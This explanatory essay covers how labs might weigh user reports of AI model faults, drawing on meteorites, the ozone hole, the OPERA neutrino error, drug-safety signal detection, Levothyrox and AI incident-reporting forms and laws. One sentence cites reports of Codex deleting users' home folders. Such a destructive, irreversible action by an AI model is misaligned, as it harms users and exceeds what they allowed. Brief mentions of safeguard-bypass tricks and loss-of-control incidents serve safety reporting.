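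Opinion began to shift after 1794, when the German physicist Ernst Chladni published a book that connected fireballs with fallen stones and argued that both came from space. According to Smithsonian Magazine, Chladni worked from written accounts and had never visited the site of a fall or interviewed witnesses. Around 1800 the chemist Edward Howard and the mineralogist Jacques-Louis de Bournon analysed stones from several falls and found them strikingly similar in composition. The iron ones contained nickel, and that combination of metals was known only in such objects. Scientists could now tell a real meteorite from a false one without having to trust whoever brought it in.

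On 26 April 1803 about 3,000 stones fell around L'Aigle, a town in Normandy. The interior minister asked for an inquiry, possibly just to quiet the public excitement, and the physicist Jean-Baptiste Biot carried it out. Biot had already spoken in favour of meteorites, so he was not neutral, but his method made up for that. He began with the local minerals and manufactured goods, as Cambridge Blog's *Jean Baptiste Biot founder of the scientific study of meteorites* (2021) describes. He searched the area, including its factories, for anything resembling the stones and found nothing, according to Linda Hall Library's *Jean-Baptiste Biot*, so the stones had not been lying there all along.

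Biot also interviewed dozens of witnesses. Amusing Planet's *The L'Aigle Meteorite Shower And The Birth of Meteoritics* (2024) explains that he thought it implausible that people from such different backgrounds had invented the story together. The stones and the testimony were decisive in combination. The stones alone could not prove that anyone had seen them fall, but the witnesses reported seeing it, and an overexcited crowd could not have scattered thousands of chemically unusual stones across the countryside.

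He also arrived at a good time. In Westrum's account, scientists accepted meteorites once they had a way to evaluate the reports, a theory to explain them and witnesses they could not fault. The chemists had already supplied a way to evaluate the reports. Most scientists took their theory from Biot and Pierre-Simon Laplace, who suggested that volcanoes on the moon had thrown the stones to Earth. This was wrong, but it persuaded people that falling stones were possible. Labs may likewise take a reported fault in a model seriously only when somebody suggests how it could happen, so they should be careful not to treat the lack of an explanation as evidence against the report.

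### The ozone readings that NASA did not delete

British scientists had measured ozone over Antarctica since 1957–58, using ground instruments that record how much ultraviolet light gets through the atmosphere. From the mid-1970s the spring values fell steadily, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *25th anniversary of the discovery of the ozone hole*. In October 1983 the reading at Halley station first dropped below 200 Dobson units, the amount of ozone that would form a layer 2 millimetres thick at ground-level pressure. Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin published the decline in *Nature* in May 1985 and blamed chlorine from industrial chemicals.

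NASA had been measuring ozone from a satellite since 1978, so people asked why it had not found the ozone hole first. The popular answer is that NASA had programmed its computer to ignore values outside the expected range, and went back to them only after the British paper appeared. Lawrence Hall of Science's *The Loss of ’84 and the Surprise of ’85* repeats this explanation for students.

The software marked ozone values below 180 units as possible errors but kept them. Richard McPeters, the head of NASA's ozone processing team, explained this in a letter printed in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Pukelsheim, 1990). The satellite made about 50 million measurements a year, some of them inevitably bad, and no reliable measurement below 180 units existed before 1983. The method for converting raw signals into ozone values was also designed for values of 200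 to 650 units and was unreliable far outside that range.

NASA's processing ran months behind, so the team reached the October 1983 data only in the summer of 1984. It noticed a sudden jump in marked values and first suspected the ageing satellite. *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Bhartia and McPeters, 2018) describes how the team ruled that out and then compared its figures with those from a ground station at the South Pole, which had long been reliable. The station's readings showed a normal 300 units. Nobody yet knew that its operators had taken them at the wrong wavelengths. New South Pole data from October 1984 agreed with the satellite, and in December the team submitted a summary of its findings to a conference held the following August.

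Bhartia and McPeters worked on the project and have a reputation to defend. Farman remembered differently that NASA was marking about 70% of the October data and nobody was looking at it, according to an oral history quoted by a reader in Gavin Schmidt's *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?* (2017). The summary submitted in December 1984, five months before the British paper came out, is good evidence that somebody had looked. McPeters traces the popular story to a colleague who had not been involved in the processing and gave a wrong answer on television.

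NASA's team compared its strange result with a trusted independent source, as a careful evaluator should, but that source was wrong. A disagreement between two instruments doesn't show which is at fault, so the team needed a third. Halley had one, but its readings were missing from the international archive that NASA used. Shanklin had written to NASA in October 1983 to ask whether satellites could confirm the low values, but the letter went to a centre in Virginia that did not run the ozone satellites. Somebody there passed it to a colleague, and no record shows that it went further.

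The satellite data for that month were still unprocessed, so a correctly addressed letter would not have got an immediate answer. But the satellite team would have known the following summer that another station had measured low ozone. The Japanese scientist Shigeru Chubachi had also reported low values, at a conference in 1984, but few people noticed. Schmidt concludes that poor communication between separate groups delayed the discovery more than excessive trust in software did.

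### The neutrinos that seemed faster than light

The OPERA experiment at the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy detected neutrinos sent from CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, about 730 kilometres away. Neutrinos are particles that pass easily through rock. In September 2011 the team announced that they were arriving about 60 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) earlier than light would. Light takes about 2.4 milliseconds to make the trip, so the neutrinos seemed to be faster by roughly 25 parts in a million. According to Einstein's theory of relativity, nothing with mass can travel faster than light.

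The OPERA team had measured the distance to within 20 centimetres, and the Swiss and German national measurement institutes had each checked the link between the clocks at the two ends. But there was strong evidence against the team's result. In 1987 detectors had caught neutrinos from an exploding star within hours of its light. If those neutrinos had exceeded the speed of light by the same proportion as OPERA's, they would have arrived about four years early. The comparison did not completely rule out the new result, because the 1987 neutrinos had less than a thousandth of the energy of OPERA's.

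Suppose that before the announcement, a physicist had put the chance that relativity fails in this way at one in a million, and the chance of a hidden timing fault of the right size at one in a hundred. Because either would make the neutrinos appear 60 nanoseconds early, the fault would still be 10,000 times as likely after the announcement, however precisely the team had measured the arrival time.

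OPERA's physicists offered no interpretation and asked others to examine the data, according to Scientific American's *Not So Fast*. They also repeated the measurement. CERN had originally sent protons in 10.5-microsecond pulses. The team could not tell which part of a pulse had produced a given neutrino, so they had to compare thousands of arrivals with the shape of the pulses. For the repeat, CERN used very short pulses, and about 20 neutrinos gave the same result. This ruled out one source of error, but CERN (2011) warned that the anomaly still needed independent measurement, correctly, because the repeat relied on the same clock as the original.

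The corrected version of *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011) explains what had gone wrong. An 8.3-kilometre optical fibre carried the time signal from the surface to the detector. In December 2011 the team found that the delay along this path was 73.2 nanoseconds longer than in 2006 and 2007, and by mid-February it had traced the difference to a badly connected optical cable. Less light was getting through, so the electronics took longer to register each pulse. The underground clock therefore ran late, and every neutrino's recorded arrival time was too early. When the team reconnected the cable, the delay returned to its old value.

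The team found a second fault that had partly hidden the first. An oscillator in the detector's clock ran slightly fast, which made neutrinos appear to arrive up to 74 nanoseconds late, depending on when in each 0.6-second cycle they arrived. With both corrections, the neutrinos came 6.5 nanoseconds early, which is consistent with the speed of light given a statistical uncertainty of 7.4 nanoseconds and a systematic one of about 8.

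On 23 February 2012, CERN disclosed both suspected faults and said that one would enlarge the anomaly and the other would shrink it (statement reproduced in Physics Today, *CERN issues statement about OPERA neutrino result*, 2012). According to EPFL, OPERA confirmed them only after a press report. In March, a neighbouring experiment, ICARUS, timed seven neutrinos from the short-pulse beam with a partly different clock system and found no sign that they travelled faster than light. In May, four experiments at Gran Sasso got the same result.

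In this case the theory was right and the surprising observation was wrong, but dismissing the observation in September would have left the cable loose. OPERA deserves the praise it received for its openness, though the team could have done better by remeasuring the fibre delay before announcing its result. The earlier measurements that Adam and colleagues list were four and five years old by then, and repeating them would probably have exposed the fault.

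### The fallacy of centrality

In 1759 John Pringle, a fellow of the Royal Society and later its president, wrote that he had read every account of meteors he could find and found no well-supported case of one reaching the ground. He argued that if meteors had really fallen, the evidence would long ago have become too strong to doubt. But in 1718 the Society's own journal had printed Henry Barham's account of a meteor striking the earth in Jamaica.

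Experts who make such arguments assume that they would know if people had reported something, which Westrum calls the fallacy of centrality. Scientists assumed that reports of real stone falls would reach them, but their distrust of the public's reports kept many away because witnesses feared ridicule. In 1755 five Calabrian shepherds saw a stone fall, and a prince sent it to the scholar Domenico Tata with a formal affidavit. Tata put the stone in a public library, but his account was not in print when Pringle wrote.

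Westrum later applied the idea to child abuse. According to a summary in Science Frontiers, his 1985 article listed both meteorites and the beating of children by their parents as realities that experts had failed to recognise. In 1946 the American radiologist John Caffey described six infants with bleeding around the brain and 23 broken limb bones between them. No known accident explained the fractures. Many doctors kept looking for accidents or bone disease until 1962, when the paediatrician Henry Kempe and colleagues described the "battered-child syndrome". Their survey of American hospitals had found 302 cases in one year.

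Paediatricians saw injured children all the time, so they had better grounds than Pringle for thinking they would know. But they learned how an injury had happened mainly from the parents, who in these cases had every reason to lie. Each doctor also saw only a few such children and could take each one for an exception.

The organisational theorist Karl Weick opened *Sensemaking in Organizations* (1995) with this history. The book argues more broadly that expectations make individuals and teams overlook important problems, according to AHRQ PSNet's summary for hospital staff, *Sensemaking in Organizations* (2015). Weick added that a good information system can make the fallacy worse, because people who trust their system are quicker to discount news from other sources. AI labs are exposed to this because the more tests and live monitoring a lab has, the more natural it is to think that a serious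 fault would already have appeared on a dashboard.

### When "we would have seen it" is a sound argument

Doubting an event because one hasn't heard of it is not always a fallacy. Westrum himself says the scientists reasonably presumed that they would have heard, and for less peculiar events they probably would have. Whether silence is evidence against an event depends on the chance that news of it would have reached the person waiting. That chance is the reporting system's equivalent of a test's sensitivity.

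The chance that a lab hears about a fault from users depends on several steps. Suppose that half the people affected by a fault in a chatbot recognise it as a fault, a tenth of those report it, and a tenth of the reports reach somebody who understands them. Each occurrence then has a 0.5% chance (0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1) of coming to the lab's attention. If the fault has occurred 100 times, the chance that the lab has heard nothing is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%. If it has occurred 2,000 times, the chance is less than 1 in 20,000. A lack of reports would therefore be strong evidence against a common fault, but almost no evidence against a rare one.

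This calculation treats each report as having an independent chance of getting through, but often a single obstacle stops them all. If support staff close every complaint of a certain kind as user error, none get through, whether the problem occurred 100 times or 2,000. Ridicule blocked reports of meteorites in this way, and so did parents' silence with reports of child abuse.

An instrument can also miss an effect simply because it isn't precise enough. Opponents of Copernicus argued that if the earth travelled around the sun, nearby stars would appear to shift over the year, and astronomers saw no shift. Copernicus replied that the stars were extremely far away. He was right, although his reply looked like an excuse. When Friedrich Bessel measured the shift of a star in 1838, it was less than one arcsecond, far too small to detect with the best instruments of the sixteenth century, which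 were accurate to about 60 arcseconds.

The ICARUS physicists, by contrast, could reasonably say that they would have seen neutrinos travelling faster than light. They used the same beam as OPERA, their timing was precise enough to show neutrinos arriving 60 nanoseconds early, and their clock system was partly separate from the one under suspicion.

Anyone who argues from a lack of reports can check how often known events go unreported. Harvey Nininger, who spent most of his life hunting for meteorites, found that even in the twentieth century people missed or concealed much of what fell. At one site in Texas, further searching raised the known weight of meteorites from 68 pounds to 1,500. A lab could run a similar check on confirmed faults by counting how many affected users complained and how many of those complaints reached the engineers.

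## How drug regulators sort reports of side effects

Drug regulators approve a medicine mainly on clinical trials, which the company that wants to sell it usually pays for. They then spend years collecting reports from doctors and patients, some of which contradict the trials. This work, called pharmacovigilance, has written rules for deciding which reports deserve investigation. A regulator faces much the same choice as an AI lab's central evaluators, but it doesn't work for the company that sells the product.

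### Why regulators need reports after the trials

A trial can easily miss a rare harm. Even if none of the 3,000 patients in a trial has a particular reaction, the rule of three still allows for about 1,000 cases among a million users. Trials are also often short, and many exclude pregnant women, very old patients and people who take several other medicines, some of whom will take the drug once it is on sale.

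A trial can also miss a common harm if it often occurs without the drug. Suppose that 1,500 people take a new medicine, another 1,500 take a placebo, and the yearly risk of a heart attack without the medicine is 1%. In a year, about 15 people in the placebo group would have a heart attack. If the medicine raises the risk by a fifth, about 18 people taking it would have one, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Among a million users, the same increase would mean 2,000 extra heart attacks a year.

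Individual reports would not help much with the heart attacks either, because a doctor can usually think of more likely causes than a new medicine. These reports are most useful when the event is rare in people who don't take the drug, or when it happens soon after a dose.

European regulators used to rely mainly on reports from health professionals. Since 2012, EU law has supported direct reporting by patients in every member state, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Guidelines on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Introductory cover note* (2025). The agency (EMA) coordinates drug regulation in the EU and runs EudraVigilance, a database of suspected side effects.

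EudraVigilance received about 1.77 million reports on marketed medicines in 2025, according to EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026). About 642,000 came from the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Patients and other consumers there sent 113,300 of them, or roughly 18%.

### The European procedure

A signal is information suggesting that a medicine may cause an event nobody had connected with it, or that a known side effect has changed, for example by becoming more frequent. EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX* (2017) also requires the link to be likely enough to justify checking. It divides signal management into steps, and EMA's *Questions & answers on signal management* (2026) explains who is currently responsible for what.

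| Step | Question | Who decides | Usual timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Do the data suggest a new or changed risk? | EMA, a national regulator or the company | Regulators get new data summaries every one, three or six months |
| Validation | Is there enough evidence to look further? | Whoever found the signal | No fixed limit |
| Confirmation | Should the EU's risk committee discuss it? | The committee member responsible for the drug, or a lead country | 30 days |
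| Prioritisation | How urgent is it, and does it need a full assessment? | The risk committee | At a committee meeting |
| Assessment | Does the evidence point to a real risk? | The risk committee, led by one member | Two months for the company to send data, then two months to assess them |
| Recommendation | What should change? | The risk committee, with a second committee's approval for some drugs | At the end of the meeting |

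The risk committee is the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee, or PRAC, which includes representatives of patients and health professionals. Companies must send it the data it asks for and may comment on the draft assessment, but they don't make the decision.

The people validating a signal first check whether the side effect is already in the product's leaflet. They then look at how many separate patients the reports describe, whether the timing fits, what else could explain the symptoms and whether the drug has a plausible mechanism for causing them. EMA lists the mechanism as one consideration among many, so regulators can pursue a report that nobody can yet explain.

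Confirming a signal means that PRAC should discuss it, not that the drug caused the harm. A committee member who declines to confirm a signal has to give reasons, which EMA shares with the companies. Regulators also record each decision and the reasons for it. Rejections are provisional, because the definitions of "non-confirmed" and "refuted" signals both refer to the evidence "at that point in time".

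To decide how urgent a signal is, PRAC considers how severe and reversible the harm is, how many people take the drug, and what would happen to patients who stopped taking it. A possible side effect of a cancer drug with no substitute therefore calls for a different response from the same side effect of a cough medicine.

Confirmation and one round of assessment can take five months, and some signals need several rounds. Regulators can therefore take provisional action, such as a warning or a restriction, before the assessment finishes. A company that recognises that a problem needs urgent attention must tell the authorities within three working days. EMA asks companies to use this route only for urgent cases so that less pressing ones do not overload it.

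Until 2025, companies could also notify regulators of possible risks through an EU trial scheme, in which they searched EudraVigilance for reports on certain drugs. They sent 61 notifications in almost eight years. Regulators considered 13 of them valid, and only one led to an assessment by PRAC. Companies may have found more risks than these figures include, since they can also report a risk by applying to change a leaflet or by including it in a periodic safety report.

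### What happened to the signals of 2025

EMA's staff reviewed 1,201 potential signals in 2025. About two thirds came from screening EudraVigilance, and most of the rest came from scientific journals. The staff closed 894 (74.4%) without validating them and kept monitoring 99. Another 33 (2.7%) went to PRAC, and 175 were still under review when the figures were compiled.

National regulators contributed another 27 signals, so PRAC considered 60 in total. It recommended changing the product information for 26 of them and found routine monitoring sufficient for 12. One signal, about elderly people who needed hospital care after receiving a live chikungunya vaccine, led to a formal review of the vaccine. PRAC had not finished assessing the other 21 by the end of the year. Of the 39 signals with an outcome, 27 led to action.

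The changes ranged from serious to minor. PRAC recommended new warnings about the antipsychotic clozapine, which can dangerously lower white blood cell counts, and an addition to the leaflet for afatinib, a cancer drug that can make eyelashes grow. It also found that enzalutamide, a prostate cancer drug, can cause a laboratory test to show falsely high blood levels of the heart drug digoxin, which could lead a doctor to reduce a correct dose.

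These figures show that regulators can set aside most potential signals and still act on a good share of the rest. They don't show how many of the 894 closed signals were real, because EMA doesn't report any later check of them. Closing a signal also doesn't mean the drug was harmless, since the side effect may already have been in the leaflet.

Some widely reported signals are not confirmed on review. In July 2023 PRAC began examining whether semaglutide, the drug in Ozempic and Wegovy, and similar medicines cause suicidal thoughts, after Iceland's regulator passed on three reports. Regulators soon had about 150 possible cases. In April 2024 the committee concluded that the evidence, which included trials and studies of health records, did not support a causal link. Millions of people were taking these drugs, and some of them would have had suicidal thoughts anyway.

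### The proportional reporting ratio

No regulator can read 1.77 million reports with equal care, so regulators use software to find drug and event combinations reported more often than expected. A common measure, the proportional reporting ratio (PRR), compares the share of a drug's reports that mention the event with the share among reports on all other drugs.

| | Reports naming the event | Reports of other events | Total |
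|---|---|---|---|
| The drug | *a* = 20 | *b* = 380 | 400 |
| All other drugs | *c* = 500 | *d* = 49,500 | 50,000 |

The formula is PRR = [*a*/(*a* + *b*)] / [*c*/(*c* + *d*)]. Here, 20 of the 400 reports on the drug (5%) mention the event, compared with 500 of the 50,000 reports on all other drugs (1%), so the PRR is 5. If the drug had no connection with the event, about four of its 400 reports would be expected to mention it.

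*Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation* (Evans, Waller and Davis, 2001) sets three minimum conditions for a signal: at least three cases, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts depart from those expected if the drug and the event were unconnected. If they were, a value of 4 or more would occur by chance a little less than one time in 20. In the example, chi-squared is about 62, so the combination easily passes.

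The method flagged 481 signals in British reports from 1996 to 1998 about 15 newly marketed drugs. On closer inspection, 70% were side effects doctors already knew about, 13% probably came from the patient's illness, and 17% needed further investigation. Finding so many known side effects is some evidence that the method works, but it also means somebody has to sort through a long list to find anything new.

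The minimum number of cases matters because a PRR can be high by chance. One report out of 20 also gives a ratio of 5 against the same background, but its 95% confidence interval starts at about 0.7, so the true ratio could easily be 1. The interval for 20 reports out of 400 starts at about 3.2. One validation study listed by EMA flagged a combination only if it had at least three reports and an interval that started above 1.

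A regulator that sets the thresholds too low has to examine many false alarms, which leaves less time for real side effects. If it sets them too high, it finds real side effects late or not at all. EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) advises organisations to measure how well their thresholds work on their own database, using side effects they already know about. To limit false alarms, it recommends requiring more reports over raising the minimum ratio, because a higher ratio could exclude a side effect that raises the risk only modestly.

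Regulators can also learn more from a large database by calculating the ratio separately for groups such as age groups or regions, because a reaction that occurs mainly in children may hardly affect the figures for all patients. But dividing a small database leaves too few cases in each group to learn anything from.

### What the ratio leaves out

A PRR of 5 does not mean that people who take the drug are five times as likely to have the event. Nobody can calculate a risk from the reports alone, because they don't show how many people took the drug without trouble. The 20 cases might have occurred among 2,000 users or two million. The ratio does tend to be higher, according to EMA, for side effects that other studies link more strongly to the drug, so it has some value as a rough guide.

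Most side effects go unreported. This can distort the ratio if people report some events more readily than others. For example, doctors may stop reporting a familiar side effect but keep reporting a surprising one. If people reported one case in ten of every event, both percentages would stay the same.

Reports of one problem can also hide another. Suppose the drug in the example also causes headaches, and patients send in 1,600 reports about them. The 20 original cases now make up only 1% of the drug's 2,000 reports, so the PRR falls from 5 to 1. The computer no longer flags those cases, even though they are as worrying as before.

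Duplicate reports, by contrast, inflate the number of cases. A patient, a doctor and the drug's maker may each report the same reaction, so one case could look like the three cases that Evans and colleagues required. EMA checked 202,820 pairs of possible duplicates in 2025. A lab that counts complaints on several websites has the same problem, and duplicates are harder to recognise if people post under different names.

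Publicity alone can produce a signal. Suppose a harmless drug has 400 reports, and four of them (1%) mention hair loss, the same share as for other drugs. Its PRR for hair loss is 1. A television programme then blames the drug for hair loss, and 40 more users report it. Hair loss now appears in 44 of 440 reports, or 10%, and the PRR rises to 10. Some people lose hair whatever drug they take, and the programme gave those taking this one a reason to report it.

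General publicity distorts the ratio less. If news coverage doubles a drug's reports of every kind, the share of reports for each event stays the same. Regulators can also check whether symptoms appeared before the coverage, since the coverage cannot have prompted a reaction that a doctor had already recorded.

### When one report is enough

Statistics are of little use for the first report of a new problem. The European Medicines Agency therefore recommends keeping a list of "designated medical events" and having staff review reports of them regardless of the proportional reporting ratio (PRR). The list includes illnesses that usually result from medicines, such as toxic epidermal necrolysis, in which large areas of skin blister and peel away.

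A single report of an illness that has few causes other than medicines is strong evidence against the medicine the patient took. If medicines cause 60% of all cases, and a patient with the illness was taking only one medicine, there is roughly a 60% chance that it caused the illness. A report of a headache is very weak evidence, because most people get headaches without taking any medicine.

A serious event is no more likely than a minor one to have been caused by the drug. Patients who take medicines for serious diseases often die of those diseases, and EMA warns that prioritizing every report of a death could produce many false signals. Seriousness is still a good reason to investigate sooner, because a mistake would do more harm. The reports of Codex deleting home folders were serious and easy to attribute, since users could see the command that had deleted them.

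An individual case is more convincing if the symptom stops when the patient stops taking the drug and returns when the patient takes it again. Doctors call these results a positive dechallenge and a positive rechallenge. As an invented example, suppose a doctor thinks there is a 20% chance that a drug is causing a patient's rash. If the drug is the cause, there is a 72% chance that the rash will clear up when the patient stops taking it and return after a new dose. If the rash has another cause, the chance of the same pattern is 5%. After seeing this pattern, the doctor should raise the estimate to about 78%.

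Anthropic's engineers used similar reasoning when they removed lines from Claude Code's system prompt to see what each one did. Software is easier to test this way because an engineer can restore an old version many times without hurting anybody. A doctor would not repeat a dose that had nearly killed a patient, and some harms persist after the drug is withdrawn. A patient who knows about the new dose may also expect the symptom to return, and that expectation can help produce it.

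### Complaints about Levothyrox in France

Levothyrox is a brand of levothyroxine, a hormone for people whose thyroid gland does not make enough of it. More than 2.5 million people in France take levothyroxine, most of them as Levothyrox. The dose has to be accurate, since too little can cause tiredness and too much can cause palpitations. In March 2017 the German company Merck introduced a new formula because the French authorities had asked for tablets with a more stable amount of the hormone. Merck kept the same hormone but replaced lactose, an inactive ingredient, with mannitol and citric acid.

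Merck had tested the new tablets in a bioequivalence trial, which checks whether two versions of a drug deliver the same amount to the blood. Each of 204 healthy volunteers took a single large dose of each version at different times. *Levothyroxine*, a post on a forum for specialists in such trials, reports that the new version delivered on average 99.3% as much hormone over 72 hours as the old one (90% confidence interval 95.6% to 103.2%). Its peak level in the blood was 101.7% of the old version's (98.8% to 104.6%). Both intervals were well inside the permitted range of 90% to 111%.

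Within months, patients complained of dizziness, cramps, headaches and hair loss. The French medicines agency, the ANSM, received 9,000 reports in 24 days. By spring 2018 the reports covered about 31,000 patients, just over 1% of users.

A sudden rise like this can reveal a fault in a product. EMA recommends watching for such rises because the PRR may stay steady even when a medicine's quality has changed. But EMA also lists publicity about unfounded fears as a possible cause. Petitions and news reports had made Levothyrox a national controversy by late summer 2017, so no one could tell from the number of complaints how many patients the new tablets had harmed. Many of the reported symptoms are also common in people with thyroid disease and in the general population.

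The French authorities acted before anyone had established the cause. The ANSM opened a telephone line and had specialist centres analyse the reports. From October 2017 pharmacies could supply imported tablets with the old formula, under the name Euthyrox, and the government also imported other brands of levothyroxine. This was a sensible provisional step, because patients who felt ill could switch while the others continued with the new tablets. The drawback was that the old formula had a weakness, which was why the authorities had asked for a new one.

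### How two versions can match on average and differ for individuals

The trial showed that the average amount of hormone in the blood had hardly changed, but patients wanted to know whether it had changed for them. Concordet, Gandia and colleagues (2019) argued in *Levothyrox® New and Old Formulations* that the trial could not show this, because two products that are equivalent on average are not necessarily interchangeable for each patient.

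Suppose that half of all patients absorb 25% more hormone from a new tablet than from the old one, and the other half absorb 20% less. Bioequivalence trials average such ratios by multiplying, and 1.25 × 0.80 is exactly 1, so the new tablet would match the old one on average, but every patient would be getting the wrong dose. A larger trial would measure the average more precisely, but the average still wouldn't reveal the two groups.

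Concordet and colleagues went back to the results for individual volunteers. They found that more than half of these results fell outside the range the trial had set for the average, according to a summary by Nicolas (2019) in *Comment on*. That sounds like strong evidence that the two versions acted differently in many people.

Nobody absorbs exactly the same amount from the same tablet every time. Sleep and digestion can vary from one test day to the next, and so can measurement errors. If each person's results vary with a standard deviation of 15% and every volunteer takes the old tablet twice, the ratio of the two results would fall outside the range of 90% to 111% for about 62% of them. So more than half of the volunteers could fall outside that range even if the old and new versions were identical.

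A better test would give each volunteer both versions at least twice. Researchers could then compare the difference between the old and new tablets with the ordinary difference between two doses of the same tablet. In the Levothyrox trial, each volunteer took each version only once, so researchers cannot use its data to separate a lasting difference between the versions from ordinary variation, or to show whether changing versions affected some patients differently from others.

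Several groups of researchers wrote to the journal to dispute the analysis. Concordet and colleagues (2019) replied in *Authors’ Reply to Coste et al* that they had never claimed to explain the patients' symptoms and had only aimed to challenge the use of an average to show that patients could safely switch. In *Authors’ Reply to Castello-Bridoux et al* (2019), they repeated that a different analysis could have shown whether hormone levels varied more within the same person on the new formula. Such variation would be a separate problem, because a patient's average dose could be right while the amount absorbed changed too much from day to day.

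Later laboratory work somewhat supports the idea of a real difference. *A Comparative pH‐Dissolution Profile Analysis of Selected Commercial Levothyroxine Formulations in Lebanon* (AlBathish, Gazy and Al Jamal, 2025) compared how four levothyroxine products dissolve, including the old and new versions of Euthyrox, and found significant differences between them. But tablets that dissolve differently in a laboratory can still deliver the same amount of hormone to the blood, so this is weaker evidence than a trial in people.

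An A/B test of an AI model has the same limit. Testing more users would not reveal that a new version is worse for some of them, unless the lab compared the versions within each group of users or gave the same users both versions several times.

### The population study and the courts

In June 2019 the ANSM published a study of French health insurance records covering about two million patients. It compared people who had switched to the new formula in 2017 with similar people who had taken the old one in 2016. Deaths and hospital admissions had not increased, but those who switched had visited doctors somewhat more often. The agency concluded that the results gave no reason to think the new formula itself was toxic, and more likely reflected the difficulties some patients have when a treatment changes.

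The study was large enough to be good evidence against a widespread serious harm. It was much less sensitive to the harms patients had reported, because hair loss, cramps or dizziness rarely put anyone in hospital. The extra visits to doctors could mean the tablets made some people feel ill, but worried patients would also have made more appointments.

Patients had more success in court. In June 2020 an appeal court in Lyon ordered Merck to pay €1,000 to each of more than 3,300 people, and France's highest civil court upheld the decision in March 2022. The courts ruled that Merck had not properly informed patients about the new formula, so the company could be at fault even if the new tablets were as good as the old ones. Later in 2022, magistrates placed Merck's French subsidiary and the ANSM under formal investigation for alleged deception. A formal investigation is not a finding of guilt,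 and both denied wrongdoing.

The dispute is now mostly about why patients felt ill. Some may have needed a different dose after the change, as can happen when people switch between levothyroxine products. Others probably had symptoms they would have had anyway and blamed the tablets after hearing the news. Expecting harm can also cause real symptoms (the nocebo effect), and patients who learned only afterwards that their medicine had changed had reason to be suspicious. Each explanation may be right for some patients, but neither the number of complaints nor the trial's average result can show how many.

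A blinded trial among the patients who complained would have been a more direct test. Doctors could have given each of them the old and new formulas several times, in random order and in identical-looking capsules. If some patients reliably felt worse on the new formula, that would have shown that it affected them, even if most other people noticed no difference.

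## Reporting channels and legal duties for AI developers

French patients who felt ill on the new Levothyrox could report it to a public agency, whereas people who see an AI model misbehave usually have to tell the company that built it. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security organisations and incident databases. They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to didn't know about the reporting options or weren't sure which one applied to a particular fault.

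| Form | What it accepts | Anonymous reports | Required fields | Total fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | Vulnerabilities | Yes | 5 | 9–20 |
| Google's AI vulnerability programme | Vulnerabilities | No | 8–9 | 10–12 |
| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | Vulnerabilities | No | 4 | 7 |
| OpenAI's "Report Content" form | Safety incidents | No | 6–9 | 12–15 |
| MITRE ATLAS, a security database | All incidents | No | 15 | 53 |

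Only three of the 12 systems let people report anonymously. HackerOne and Bugcrowd handle companies' reports of security vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses that could lead to harm, typically because an attacker exploits them. The table has no obvious place for a developer to report that a coding agent has started making careless mistakes, but developers can use other routes, such as sending feedback from inside Claude Code.

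Engineers also need to know the model's version and whether the person used a website, the API or another company's app, but most of the forms have a field only for the model's name or leave the rest to an open text box. During the Claude Code faults of March 2026, a report that gave only "Opus 4.6" would not have shown whether the person was using Claude Code or the API, which was unaffected.

Some tricks for getting past safeguards work on many companies' models, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors. The person who discovers such a trick therefore has to fill in a different form for each company.

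### One form for several recipients

Longpre and colleagues built a single form, FLARE-AI, to reduce this work. People filling it in first state whether the fault has already caused harm, whether somebody could exploit it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the form directs them to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime. Otherwise, the first two answers determine which questions follow.

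FLARE-AI lets the reporter download the finished report or send it to several recipients at once. If the report names a model, the software suggests sending it to the model's developer and to the relevant security teams and incident databases. The report is in a standard format that recipients can sort automatically. By default, FLARE-AI keeps no copy, which avoids creating a central store of unfixed faults that attackers could steal.

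People who report faults wanted a short form, while those who receive reports wanted more detail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people notice a fault. If 10% of them complete a seven-field form and a fifth of those identify the version, the company gets 100 reports, 20 of which its engineers can use. If 1% complete a 53-field form, it gets ten reports, all of them usable. The short form produces twice as many usable reports, but staff also have to sort through 80 unusable ones. FLARE-AI requires six fields and makes the rest optional, so a hurried user can file a brief report and a security researcher can add the steps for reproducing the fault.

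Security researchers tested early versions of the form by reporting real flaws they had found, and their comments led to clearer wording and more "unknown" options. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs. The form cannot make a company act on the reports it receives, and it does not prepare reports for regulators.

### What the law requires

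The main rules for AI developers require companies to tell the authorities about certain serious events, and in each case the company is the first to decide whether such an event has occurred. None of these rules specifies how a lab must weigh a field report against its own tests.

| Rule | Applies from | What starts the clock | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system | The provider, or in some cases the business using the system, becomes aware of a serious incident | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for the gravest disruptions |
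| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | August 2025 | The company knows or reasonably suspects that its model caused serious harm | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | The developer discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | The developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns facts that support a reasonable belief that it has | 72 hours |
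| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | The developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred | 72 hours |

All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

### How the American states define an incident

The state laws cover frontier models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and Illinois uses the same list. Two of them apply only if death or bodily injury results from a loss of control over a model or from someone stealing or tampering with its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds.

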